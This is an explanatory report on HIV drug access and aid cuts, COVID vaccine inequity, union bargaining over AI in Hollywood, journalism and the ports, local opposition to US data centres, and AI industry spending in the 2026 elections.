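From 1996, poor countries waited about five years for an affordable price and seven or eight for enough money to buy the drugs in large quantities. Deaths worldwide peaked in the eighth year.

South Africa waited longer for HIV medicines than it had to, mainly because of its own government rather than drug companies. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government resisted providing the drugs even as prices fell. The Treatment Action Campaign sued, and in July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine available to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The government agreed to a national treatment programme only in late 2003.

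*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports an estimate that more than 330,000 South Africans died between 2000 and 2005 because of this delay. Researchers compared the number of people who received the drugs with the number the country could reasonably have treated, then calculated how many more would have lived. They separately estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV infections that could have been prevented. The totals depend on a judgement about what was feasible, but they don't assume that South Africa could have treated everyone at once.

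South Africans could vote throughout this period, and in 2004 they re-elected Mbeki's party with about 70 percent of the vote. A well-organised minority used another form of power, the right to sue in independent courts, to force a change that elections had not yet brought.

### Why COVID vaccines came late

Britain gave the first COVID vaccine outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020. Ghana received its first doses through COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, eleven weeks later. This was much faster than the arrival of HIV drugs in poor countries, but the early shipments were small. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had given roughly 1.7 doses per person, while low-income countries had given about one dose for every nine people.

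*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on officially reported COVID deaths. Poorer countries missed much of this benefit. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries in the first months of vaccination. It estimates that vaccinating people as fast as selected rich countries did would have prevented between 54 and 94 percent of deaths in that period. Receiving the same number of doses they actually got, but as early as rich countries did, would have prevented between 6 and 50 percent. The second estimate is more realistic, because some of these countries probably didn't have enough clinics and staff to vaccinate as fast as rich ones.

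Rich governments got the early COVID vaccine doses because they had ordered them first. By the end of 2020, countries with about a seventh of the world's people had reserved more than half of the expected supply of the leading vaccines. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over.

The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine funds, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 so that countries could pool their orders. It raised money more slowly than rich governments signed contracts, and it relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports for months. COVAX delivered fewer than half of the two billion doses it had planned for that year. By June 2022 WHO's African region had received 625 million doses, two-thirds of them from COVAX. The total was 40 percent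 of what the region needed to vaccinate 70 percent of its people, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

India and the rich countries both kept doses at home because their own voters wanted them. In the British and American cases, votes helped people claim a share of what their country produced, but with vaccines, voters' power in the producing countries made people elsewhere wait longer. In early 2021, each dose sent abroad left one fewer at home. HIV drugs did not create this conflict in 2001, because Cipla could make more pills for Malawi without leaving anyone in Boston short.

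Sharing more doses might still have been in rich countries' interest. Each dollar they spent on vaccinating poorer countries saved them $28 in economic losses, according to *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19*. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, they would have saved more than they spent. But voters could more easily notice doses leaving the country than a recession that had been avoided.

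### Whether rich countries' orders helped everyone

Defenders of the early orders argue that without them there would have been far fewer vaccines to share. The American government committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna for research and 100 million doses, and $1.95 billion to Pfizer for another 100 million, before either company had finished its trials. Guaranteed sales let companies build up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Both companies developed their vaccines in less than a year, a process that had usually taken years.

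This is a good explanation of the speed, and of why governments ordered so much. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would succeed, so it made sense to buy several. The same explanation is a weaker defence of what rich countries did in the second half of 2021, when they knew that several vaccines worked and were giving third doses to healthy adults while many African nurses had not had a first.

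Governments also argued about patents. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend intellectual property rules for COVID products until the pandemic ended. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. In June 2022, long after the worst shortage, WTO members settled for looser rules on compulsory licences for vaccines.

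Opponents of the waiver said the real problem was a lack of factories, materials and expertise, and they were probably right about 2021. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID patents during the pandemic, yet no competitor was selling a copy of its vaccine by the end of 2021. Chemists can analyse an HIV pill and work out how to make it, but a vaccine depends on processes that outsiders find hard to reproduce. A waiver would not have made companies teach outsiders those processes. But it might have helped later. By early 2022 the South African company Afrigen had made a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine without Moderna's help.

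### The aid cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025 the new American president, Donald Trump, froze foreign aid, and four days later his administration told aid programmes to stop work. PEPFAR was then supporting treatment for about 20.6 million people. A waiver soon allowed treatment to resume, but not most prevention work. International funding for HIV fell by 18 percent that year, from $8.8 billion to $7.3 billion, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026).

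*The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened at 31,628 clinics and community sites that PEPFAR supported.

| PEPFAR-supported service | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| People on treatment | −1% |
| HIV tests | −18% |
| New HIV diagnoses | −25% |
| People starting treatment | −24% |
| People starting preventive drugs | −33% |
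| Health workers serving patients | −24% |

Some of these declines reflect missing reports. At clinics that reported in every quarter, diagnoses fell by 13 percent. Clinics that stopped reporting had been treating 441,822 people, and the data don't show how many of them found treatment elsewhere.

HIV treatment held up better than many experts had feared. The number of people on treatment worldwide rose by 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with about 4 percent in a typical earlier year (Rigby 2026). But the Center for Global Development's *PEPFAR's Stable Numbers are Hiding Lost Progress* points out that the number on treatment is a running total, which can stay steady while fewer new patients join. Someone who misses an HIV test this year may not fall ill for several years.

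Fewer people received drugs to prevent HIV in 2025 than in 2024, but the size of the drop is uncertain. In June 2026 UNAIDS put it at 1.2 million people. In November it revised the figure to 446,000, according to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026).

Estimates of deaths are even more uncertain. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* cites modelled estimates that disruption to PEPFAR had caused more than 120,000 deaths by November 2025. Nobody has counted these deaths, and UNAIDS's estimate of AIDS deaths in 2025 is among the lowest in more than 30 years. Both estimates could be right, because deaths might have fallen further without the cuts. Forecasts of up to 4.1 million extra deaths by 2030 assumed that PEPFAR would end completely or almost completely, which has not happened.

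Treatment may have survived because stopping it would kill people whom doctors know by name. *Long-Term Costs and Health Impact of Continued Global Fund Support* estimated in 2011 that patients then on treatment through the Global Fund would all be dead by 2020 if their treatment stopped. People who will catch HIV in 2028 because a clinic closed in 2025 cannot organise to keep it open, because they don't know they will be infected.

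### Lenacapavir, and who pays for it

The newest HIV drug is reaching poor countries much faster than the first ones did. Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead, prevents infection with two injections a year. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025, and its list price was about $28,000 a year. Gilead had already licensed six companies to make generic versions for 120 mostly poorer countries. According to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026), the first generic doses reached Zambia and Uganda in November 2026, which was 17 months after the American approval. In *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), UNAIDS expects generics to cost $40 a year in eligible countries from 2027.

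Few people have received lenacapavir so far. By October 2026 Gilead's version had reached 175,000 people in nine African countries, and Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) reports that demand far exceeded supply. The Global Fund and its partners plan to reach 3 million people by 2028, but UNAIDS estimates that 20 million need preventive drugs of some kind to make a real difference to the epidemic. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) warns that a lack of the tablets people take when they start the injections could also undermine the rollout. Gilead's licence excludes Brazil, which took part in the drug's trials, and the Brazilian government is considering a compulsory licence.

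At $40 per person a year, lenacapavir for 20 million people would cost $800 million a year, not counting clinics and staff. That is little more than half of what international donors cut from HIV funding in 2025. Prices of the older drugs have stayed low because many companies now make them and no single government can reverse that. Donor funding is much less secure. An order from Washington stopped it within days, and the patients who depended on it could not vote in US elections.

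Low- and middle-income countries raised their own HIV spending by 4 percent (roughly $0.4 billion) in 2025, which made up for about a quarter of the fall in foreign funding. Patients in democracies can at least press their own governments to spend more. But foreign donors had supplied up to 98 percent of HIV funding in Nigeria and 94 percent in Mozambique, and many of the affected countries owe two or three times as much in debt payments as they spend on health.

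## Hollywood writers and other unions that bargained over AI

African patients had little direct leverage over the companies that owned HIV drugs, but Hollywood screenwriters had more over the studios, which could not make new shows for long without them. In 2023 they became one of the first large groups of workers to strike over generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request. Both sides published their positions as talks broke down, so readers can compare what the studios offered before the strike with what they accepted after it.

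### What the writers asked for and what they got

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents most people who write American films and scripted television. About 11,500 writers went on strike for 148 days, starting on 2 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Their original complaints were mostly about streaming, which had brought shorter seasons, smaller writing staffs and low residuals (the payments writers receive when a show is reused). AI had seemed a lesser demand, but Fortune (2023) reported that no issue resonated more during the strike.

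The table compares the positions that the WGA (2023) published as talks collapsed with the guild's summary of the final contract.

| Issue | Guild's demand | Studios' offer, 1 May | Contract, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as author | AI may not write scripts or serve as source material | Annual meetings about technology | AI text is neither a script nor source material |
| Training AI on scripts | Ban | Annual meetings about technology | No agreement |
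| Minimum staff for an eight-episode series | 7 writers | None | 5 writers |
| Rises in minimum pay over three years | 6%, 5%, 5% | 4%, 3%, 2% | 5%, 4%, 3.5% |
| Bonus for widely watched streaming shows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value to writers per year | $429 million | $86 million | $233 million |

The last figure is the guild's own estimate. By that estimate, the strike moved the studios slightly more than 40% of the way from their offer to the guild's demands.

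The studios bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Two days into the strike, AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023) argued that AI needed "a lot more discussion" and that the existing contract already allowed only a person to be a writer. This was true, but a studio could still have generated a bad draft with a chatbot and hired a person to fix it at the rewrite rate. A screenwriter usually earns more for a first draft than for rewriting someone else's, and has a better claim to the credit that determines residuals.

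The new contract closed that gap. A writer who receives an AI draft gets the pay and credit of a first writer, and the company has to disclose that AI produced it. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to, according to the WGA summary.

Studios can still generate scripts under these terms, but doing so saves them much less on writers' pay. The staffing rule may protect jobs more directly. The AMPTP had called it a "hiring quota", which is fair because a series of seven to twelve episodes needs at least five writers even if AI lets three do the work. But the rule does not apply when one person writes every episode, and good AI tools could make that more common.

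On training, the guild kept only its right to argue that using scripts this way breaks the contract or the law. American screenwriters usually work as employees, which lets them unionise but gives the studios the copyright in what they write. Unlike a novelist, who can refuse to license a book to an AI company, a screenwriter usually has to persuade a studio to refuse.

### Why the studios gave way

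The studios could not easily replace the strikers. All the major companies had signed the guild's contract, and a writer who crossed the picket line risked losing the chance to work with the guild's members later. Late-night shows stopped almost at once, but other productions continued for longer because the studios had a stock of finished scripts.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike on 14 July and stopped much of what was still filming. Fortune (2023) reported that by early August production had largely shut down across the country and Sony had withdrawn the release date of a Spider-Man film. The strike lasted 118 days. SAG-AFTRA (2023) announced that its members approved a contract in December by 78 percent to 22. The contract required consent and pay for digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's face or voice.

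Public opinion helped too. In a Gallup poll that August, 72 percent of Americans sided with the writers and 19 percent with the studios. The demands were also cheap for companies of that size. The WGA (2023) calculated in August that its remaining proposals would cost Disney $72 million a year and Netflix $65 million, or about 0.1 and 0.2 percent of their revenue. Those percentages make the demands look more affordable than they were, because most streaming services were losing money, but the studios were also losing releases every month. Camera operators, drivers and caterers lost months of pay as well, and the writers' contract gave them nothing in return.

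### The contracts of 2026

Neither union went on strike when its contract ran out in 2026. Writers approved a four-year deal in April with 90 percent in favour. It keeps the 2023 AI terms and requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the WGA's summary of the deal lists no right to be paid.

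The guild put most of its effort into health insurance. Fewer jobs meant fewer contributions to its health fund, while medical costs kept rising. The studios agreed to contribute an extra $280 million over four years, and writers accepted higher premiums and a higher earnings threshold for coverage. Minimum pay rises by 1.5 percent in the first year, compared with 5 percent after the strike.

Actors won more on AI. The most contentious issue was synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look human but copy no particular person. Under the terms in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers state that they do not intend to use one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". If a producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than a human actor's fee. But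 the two sides did not define "significant additional value", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes, so an arbitrator may have to.

The contract also stops producers from using an actor's replica during a strike when the actor could have refused to work. This may be its most important AI clause, because it protects the actors' ability to bargain over the others. The guild's summary of the writers' contract lists nothing similar, and a writers' strike would put much less pressure on a studio that could produce usable scripts without them.

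Similar terms have spread to related contracts. Public television writers won the 2023 AI protections at the end of 2024, according to the guild's magazine *Written By*. Directors secured an employer-funded training programme in 2026, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), by the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis.

### Enforcing a clause at Politico

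The clearest test of whether a union can enforce AI terms comes from journalism. Politico's contract with its journalists, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before it introduces AI that would materially change their jobs. It also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. That year Politico published unedited AI summaries of the Democratic convention and offered subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports. The union filed grievances in August 2024.

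An arbitrator ruled for the journalists in November 2025, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). In May 2026, Politico agreed to shut both products down permanently. Enforcement took 21 months, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

Part of the ruling may also help journalists only briefly. The arbitrator found that the tools made glaring errors and that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match people's accuracy. A better tool could meet that standard, although the company would still have to give notice and bargain. The clause also doesn't guarantee anyone a job. The union said it represented more than 270 journalists when it announced the ruling and more than 225 in NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026), without explaining the difference.

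### Fewer jobs, mostly because there are fewer shows

Hollywood writers have lost a lot of work since the strike. Television writing jobs fell by 42 percent, from 3,138 in the 2022–23 season to 1,819 in 2023–24, according to the WGA. The strike shortened the 2023–24 season.

AI can explain very little of this fall. The number of series dropped from 362 to 228. Each series had employed 8.7 writers on average, and at that rate 228 series would have employed 1,976 people. Fewer series therefore account for about 88 percent of the lost jobs, and smaller staffs for the rest. If studios had been replacing junior writers with AI, those writers should have lost the most jobs, but their share of jobs only fell from 26 to 25 percent.

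The cuts to production also began before ChatGPT existed. Meredith Stiehm, then president of the guild's western branch, told NPR (2024) that studios started cutting back in 2022, when Netflix lost subscribers and investors began to doubt that streaming would pay. Some writers suspected that the studios were also taking revenge for the strike, but that suspicion is hard to test.

Writing work had not recovered by 2025. That year, 27 percent fewer members of the guild's western branch reported earnings than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, which summarises a Deadline report. Actors have had similar trouble. *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* (Fuster, 2026) describes many who struggle to pay union dues or qualify for health cover. AI may explain more of the recent losses than of the first ones, but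 nobody has separated its effect from that of falling production. Written By reported in 2025 that the guild had met every major studio and had seen no evidence that any of them were generating scripts with AI. The AI clauses may have deterred them, or the tools may not yet have been good enough.

A union contract can raise the price of scripts without making studios order more of them. Writers who kept working did fairly well. Between the first nine months of 2022 and the same months of 2024, screenwriters' total earnings fell by 6 percent, but the number working fell by 15 percent, so the average screenwriter with work earned about 10 percent more before inflation.

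### Dockworkers and the cost to everyone else

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts had even more leverage. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association walked out on 1 October 2024 at ports from Maine to Texas, and importers had few other ways to bring in their goods. After three days, employers offered raises of about 62 percent over six years, which would take the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour. The union ended the strike while the two sides negotiated over automation.

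They settled in January 2025, a month after President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union, and members approved the contract by almost 99 percent. The contract bans equipment that works without any human involvement. Ports can install partly automated machinery, such as remotely operated cranes, but only after agreeing with the union on staffing and job protections.

Critics object that this protects well-paid insiders at the expense of shippers and, eventually, shoppers. They have a point about the pay, since the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor found that about a third of the port's longshoremen earned more than $200,000 in 2019–20. Most people who buy imported goods earn far less, and they were not represented in the negotiations.

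The cost of the ban on full automation is less clear. In *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018), the consultancy McKinsey found that automated ports had operating costs 15 to 35 percent lower than conventional ones but were 7 to 15 percent less productive. On those figures, the ban mostly deprives terminal owners of savings, which would reach shoppers only if competition made the owners pass some of them on. Better software could make automated ports more productive, and the contract would then delay improvements that benefit many more people than it protects.

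### Workers without a union

Freelance translators, illustrators and copywriters cannot bargain collectively as the dockworkers did. American labour law protects collective bargaining by employees, but antitrust law can treat independent contractors who agree on a minimum price as a cartel. The European Union relaxed its approach in 2022 for self-employed people who work alone, but most of them still have no organisation to bargain for them.

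*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) of freelancers on an online platform. The study compared occupations more and less exposed to generative AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT and two image generators. Freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and income. For those who did writing work, monthly jobs fell by about 2 percent and monthly earnings by about 5 percent. A strong record of past work gave no protection, and some of the best freelancers lost the most, which suggests that individual skill may not make up for the lack of a union.

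Customer service staff are usually employees, but few in the American private sector have a union. Marciniak cites a study of 5,172 support agents who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant. Without a union contract, their employer could decide whether to use that gain for higher pay, shorter hours or fewer agents.

More recent payroll data suggest that younger workers are losing out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed millions of American employees through July 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service and programming, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs at the same firms. Pay hardly changed, so employers adjusted through hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no such damage in Denmark.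 It ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent in 11 exposed occupations, although that average could hide losses among beginners.

Unlike the freelancers, unionised television writers could set terms for the work that remained, but none of this proves that a union saves jobs from AI. They lost a far larger share of their work than the freelancers did, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

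### Sharing the gains or slowing the change

Nobody keeps an official count of workers whose contracts mention AI. The largest such contracts in the United States cover about 160,000 members of SAG-AFTRA, 100,000 film crew, directors and writers, and 40,000 hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas. Together they cover roughly 300,000 people, including many actors who rarely work, or 0.2 percent of American employees. Counting older clauses about automation, such as the dockworkers', would raise the total, but nine in ten American employees have no union to negotiate either kind of clause.

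Most of these clauses slow the adoption of AI or preserve existing pay for a job. A writer who receives an AI draft earns what a first writer would have earned, and the studio keeps any other savings. Actors come closer to getting a share of the savings. When a producer uses a digital replica that the actor or someone else has already made, the 2026 contract guarantees at least a day's pay at the standard rate for day performers, plus residuals if a human performance would have earned them. But that minimum does not rise with the producer's savings.

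The writers' streaming bonus depends on a show's success, but it pays few people. The A.V. Club's *Only 4% of streaming output qualifies as a hit* (2026) reports that fewer than 30 Netflix titles qualified in 2025. Under their 2023 contracts, Las Vegas casino workers who lose their jobs to technology are promised $2,000 for each year of service. A worker with 15 years of service would receive $30,000, which would help with retraining but would not make up for losing a career.

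Dockworkers on the West Coast made a more ambitious bargain in 1960. They let employers bring in new machinery in return for about $5 million a year, a guarantee against layoffs and money for older men to retire early. Shipping containers then transformed the ports, and employers saved several times what they had paid. The workers shared in the gains, but they had agreed to a fixed payment before anyone knew how large the gains would be.

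The current contracts for writers, actors and dockworkers expire between May and September 2030. The unions' bargaining power then will depend on how long studios and ports could operate without their members.

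## Local opposition to data centres in the United States

Residents who object to a planned data centre can delay an AI company's project without belonging to a union or working in the industry. A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest ones for training and running AI models use as much electricity as a city. To build one, a company needs land, permits, usually water, and a connection to the grid. Local and state bodies control most of these, and many of their leaders have to win elections.

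| What the company needs | Who can refuse or delay it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Land zoned for the purpose | Township, city or county board | Loudoun County, Virginia, September 2026 |
| City water | City council | Tucson, Arizona, August 2025 |
| Environmental permits | State agency | New York, July 2026 |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator and state regulators | Texas, August 2026 |

In American politics it is easier to block a change than to make one, and here that works in the residents' favour.

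Opponents of local data centres also have public opinion behind them. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI is developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Kearney and Crooks (2026), in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*, cite a November exit poll in which 76 percent of voters opposed a new data centre in their community. Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. These objections overlap with opposition to AI but are not the same, since someone could hold all of them and have no view on who should own AI.

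### Counting the projects

Most of the widely quoted numbers on local opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, which tracks local disputes and sells detailed reports on them. Its figures for 2025 appear in Fortune (2026), and those for 2026 in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a narrower count for the third quarter of 2026, in which the climate company Relae includes only projects that stopped because of community opposition. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives the dollar value.

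| Period | What the count includes | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

In Data Center Watch's first count, which covered about two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. The dollar values are what developers said they would spend, and a delayed project may still go ahead. A few huge projects can also make up most of a total. The second quarter of 2025 alone accounted for $98 billion, more than 60 percent of that year's figure.

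Stricter counts are much smaller but show the same trend. The climate news site Heatmap found that local opposition led to two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Relae counted 16 in one quarter, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

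Local opposition has not stopped the building boom. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the cancellations as real but "not the whole story". Some delays have other causes, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside local opposition.

### From town halls to statewide pauses

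In 2026, governments began to restrict data centres before anyone had proposed one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one lasting through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials worried about water. Seventeen ballot measures on data centres advanced in the 2026 election cycle.

New York went furthest among the states. In June its legislature passed a one-year data centre moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. In July Governor Kathy Hochul issued a separate order pausing state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more until officials finish studying their effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets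 no deadline, as the law firm Foley (2026) points out.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes safeguards, including protections for workers and electricity customers. They would use the halt to bargain over AI as a whole, which no county can do. The bill has not become law.

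Texas is a harder test of public opinion because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, turned against data centres a few months after supporting them. In June he asked regulators what they were doing to stop data centres from adding to the public's costs, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. On 3 August he ordered them to audit proposed data centres before approving any more connections to the grid. The grid operator was tracking more than 1,800 projects, for which developers had requested 474 gigawatts, over five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Many of these projects would probably never have been built.

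Governor Abbott's pause on data centre approvals in Texas held up 250 to 300 projects for several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*, but it did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In September, Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, describes this as the latest of several steps before the election.

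Abbott still lost to his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a full moratorium and won 56 percent of the vote. Two weeks later, state officials resumed processing environmental permits (Foxhall, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

It is unclear whether data centres caused Abbott's defeat. Martin and Baddour (2026), in *Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*, give public anger over them part of the credit for the Democrats' win. But Democrats also won control of Congress that day, and a political scientist quoted by Radcliffe (2026), in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, thought that Abbott had done little wrong except belong to the wrong party that year. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections. It is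 more certain that Abbott thought it might, and that he changed his policy within months. British mill workers without votes could not count on politicians to respond to them in this way.

### What Saline Township got

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone about 575 acres of farmland for a data centre that would serve OpenAI and Oracle. The company promised 2,500 construction jobs and about 450 permanent ones. Residents worried about their wells, electricity bills and noise, and many did not want to lose the farmland. In September the elected township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning.

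The developer and the landowners sued within days. Michigan law doesn't let a township ban a type of land use completely if there is a demonstrated need for it, and Saline had no land zoned for data centres. The board faced an expensive case that it could easily lose, and it settled in October.

The settlement let the project go ahead. In return, the developer agreed to pay about $14 million: $8 million to local fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million to a community fund. It also accepted a noise limit at the edge of the site, a cooling system that reuses its water, and restrictions on expansion. Construction began soon after. Fortune valued the project at $16 billion in May 2026. The payments equal less than 0.1 percent of that value, or about $6,000 per resident, though the fire departments also serve neighbouring areas.

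In December 2025, state regulators separately approved electricity contracts that require the data centre to pay, for 19 years, for at least 80 percent of the power it has reserved, even if it uses less. This protects other customers if demand for AI falls and the utility is left with equipment nobody needs. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected that the regulators had approved the contracts without a full hearing and with parts hidden from the public.

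The residents who wanted no data centre lost, but the board's refusal probably won something, because the township would have had less reason to expect $14 million if it had agreed at once. The refusal might have won more if the board had been able to make it permanent.

Other communities stopped a project but gained nothing else. According to Fortune, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests. The withdrawal was a complete success for anyone who only wanted to avoid the noise, but it produced no tax revenue for schools.

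In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to annex the site of a large data centre. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer kept the site, just outside the city, but responded to the refusal by switching to a design that needs far less water for cooling. The city gave up the tax revenue and most of its say over the project.

### Whether data centres raise household bills

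A large new customer can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If supplying it adds $100 million a year to the utility's costs, the average price falls to about 9.2 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new power stations and lines, the average price rises to about 11.7 cents, and households pay more unless regulators make the data centre cover the difference.

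Evidence is mixed on whether growing demand for electricity raises its price. Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025) that states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Much of that growth came while grids still had spare capacity, so the finding is a poor guide to what happens once capacity runs short.

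That has already happened on the PJM grid, which serves about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. The cost rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26, and the grid's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later bill to existing and expected data centres. That is about $139 a year for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Residents paid a share wherever they lived on the grid, even if their village had kept a data centre out.

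A 2024 report by the Virginia legislature's research office found that data centres were paying their own share of the state's electricity costs at the time, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

Rules on who pays for electricity can keep some of the cost of data centres off household bills. In 2025 Ohio regulators required large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years. Requests for power there then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that developers had been asking for far more than they expected to use. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres and not to ask towns for property tax breaks. A rule like Ohio's protects households more reliably than a promise like Microsoft's, because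 a company can drop a promise when the protests stop.

Tax revenue can be a much larger benefit than community payments. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, gets well over a third of its general revenue from them and has cut the tax rate on homes. Even so, the county board voted in September 2026 to pause new data centre applications, according to the trade publication DCD. States have often given up tax revenue from data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centre equipment cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

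### AI money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors have far more money than the residents. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on AI and much else, and OpenAI spent about $3 million. The industry has also pressed for federal law to override state rules on AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most such rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. He told the advisers to leave most state laws on data centre infrastructure alone, so the order did not threaten residents' main source of leverage.

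The industry tries to influence elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, has money from Anthropic and supports more regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the author of a state bill to regulate AI, who lost his congressional primary in New York.

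The industry did worse in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together. By the day after the election, twelve competitive races had results, and the side these groups backed had lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Leading the Future had mostly stayed out of competitive races. By late October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost.

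These defeats show that money could not rescue candidates in a bad year for their party, but they are weaker evidence that voters punished anyone for taking it. The super PACs also supported many candidates in safe seats, who White notes were always going to win and who will vote on AI laws. Spending on them may buy more influence than spending on close races would have, because a member of Congress who has seen $21.3 million go into one primary has a reason to be careful.

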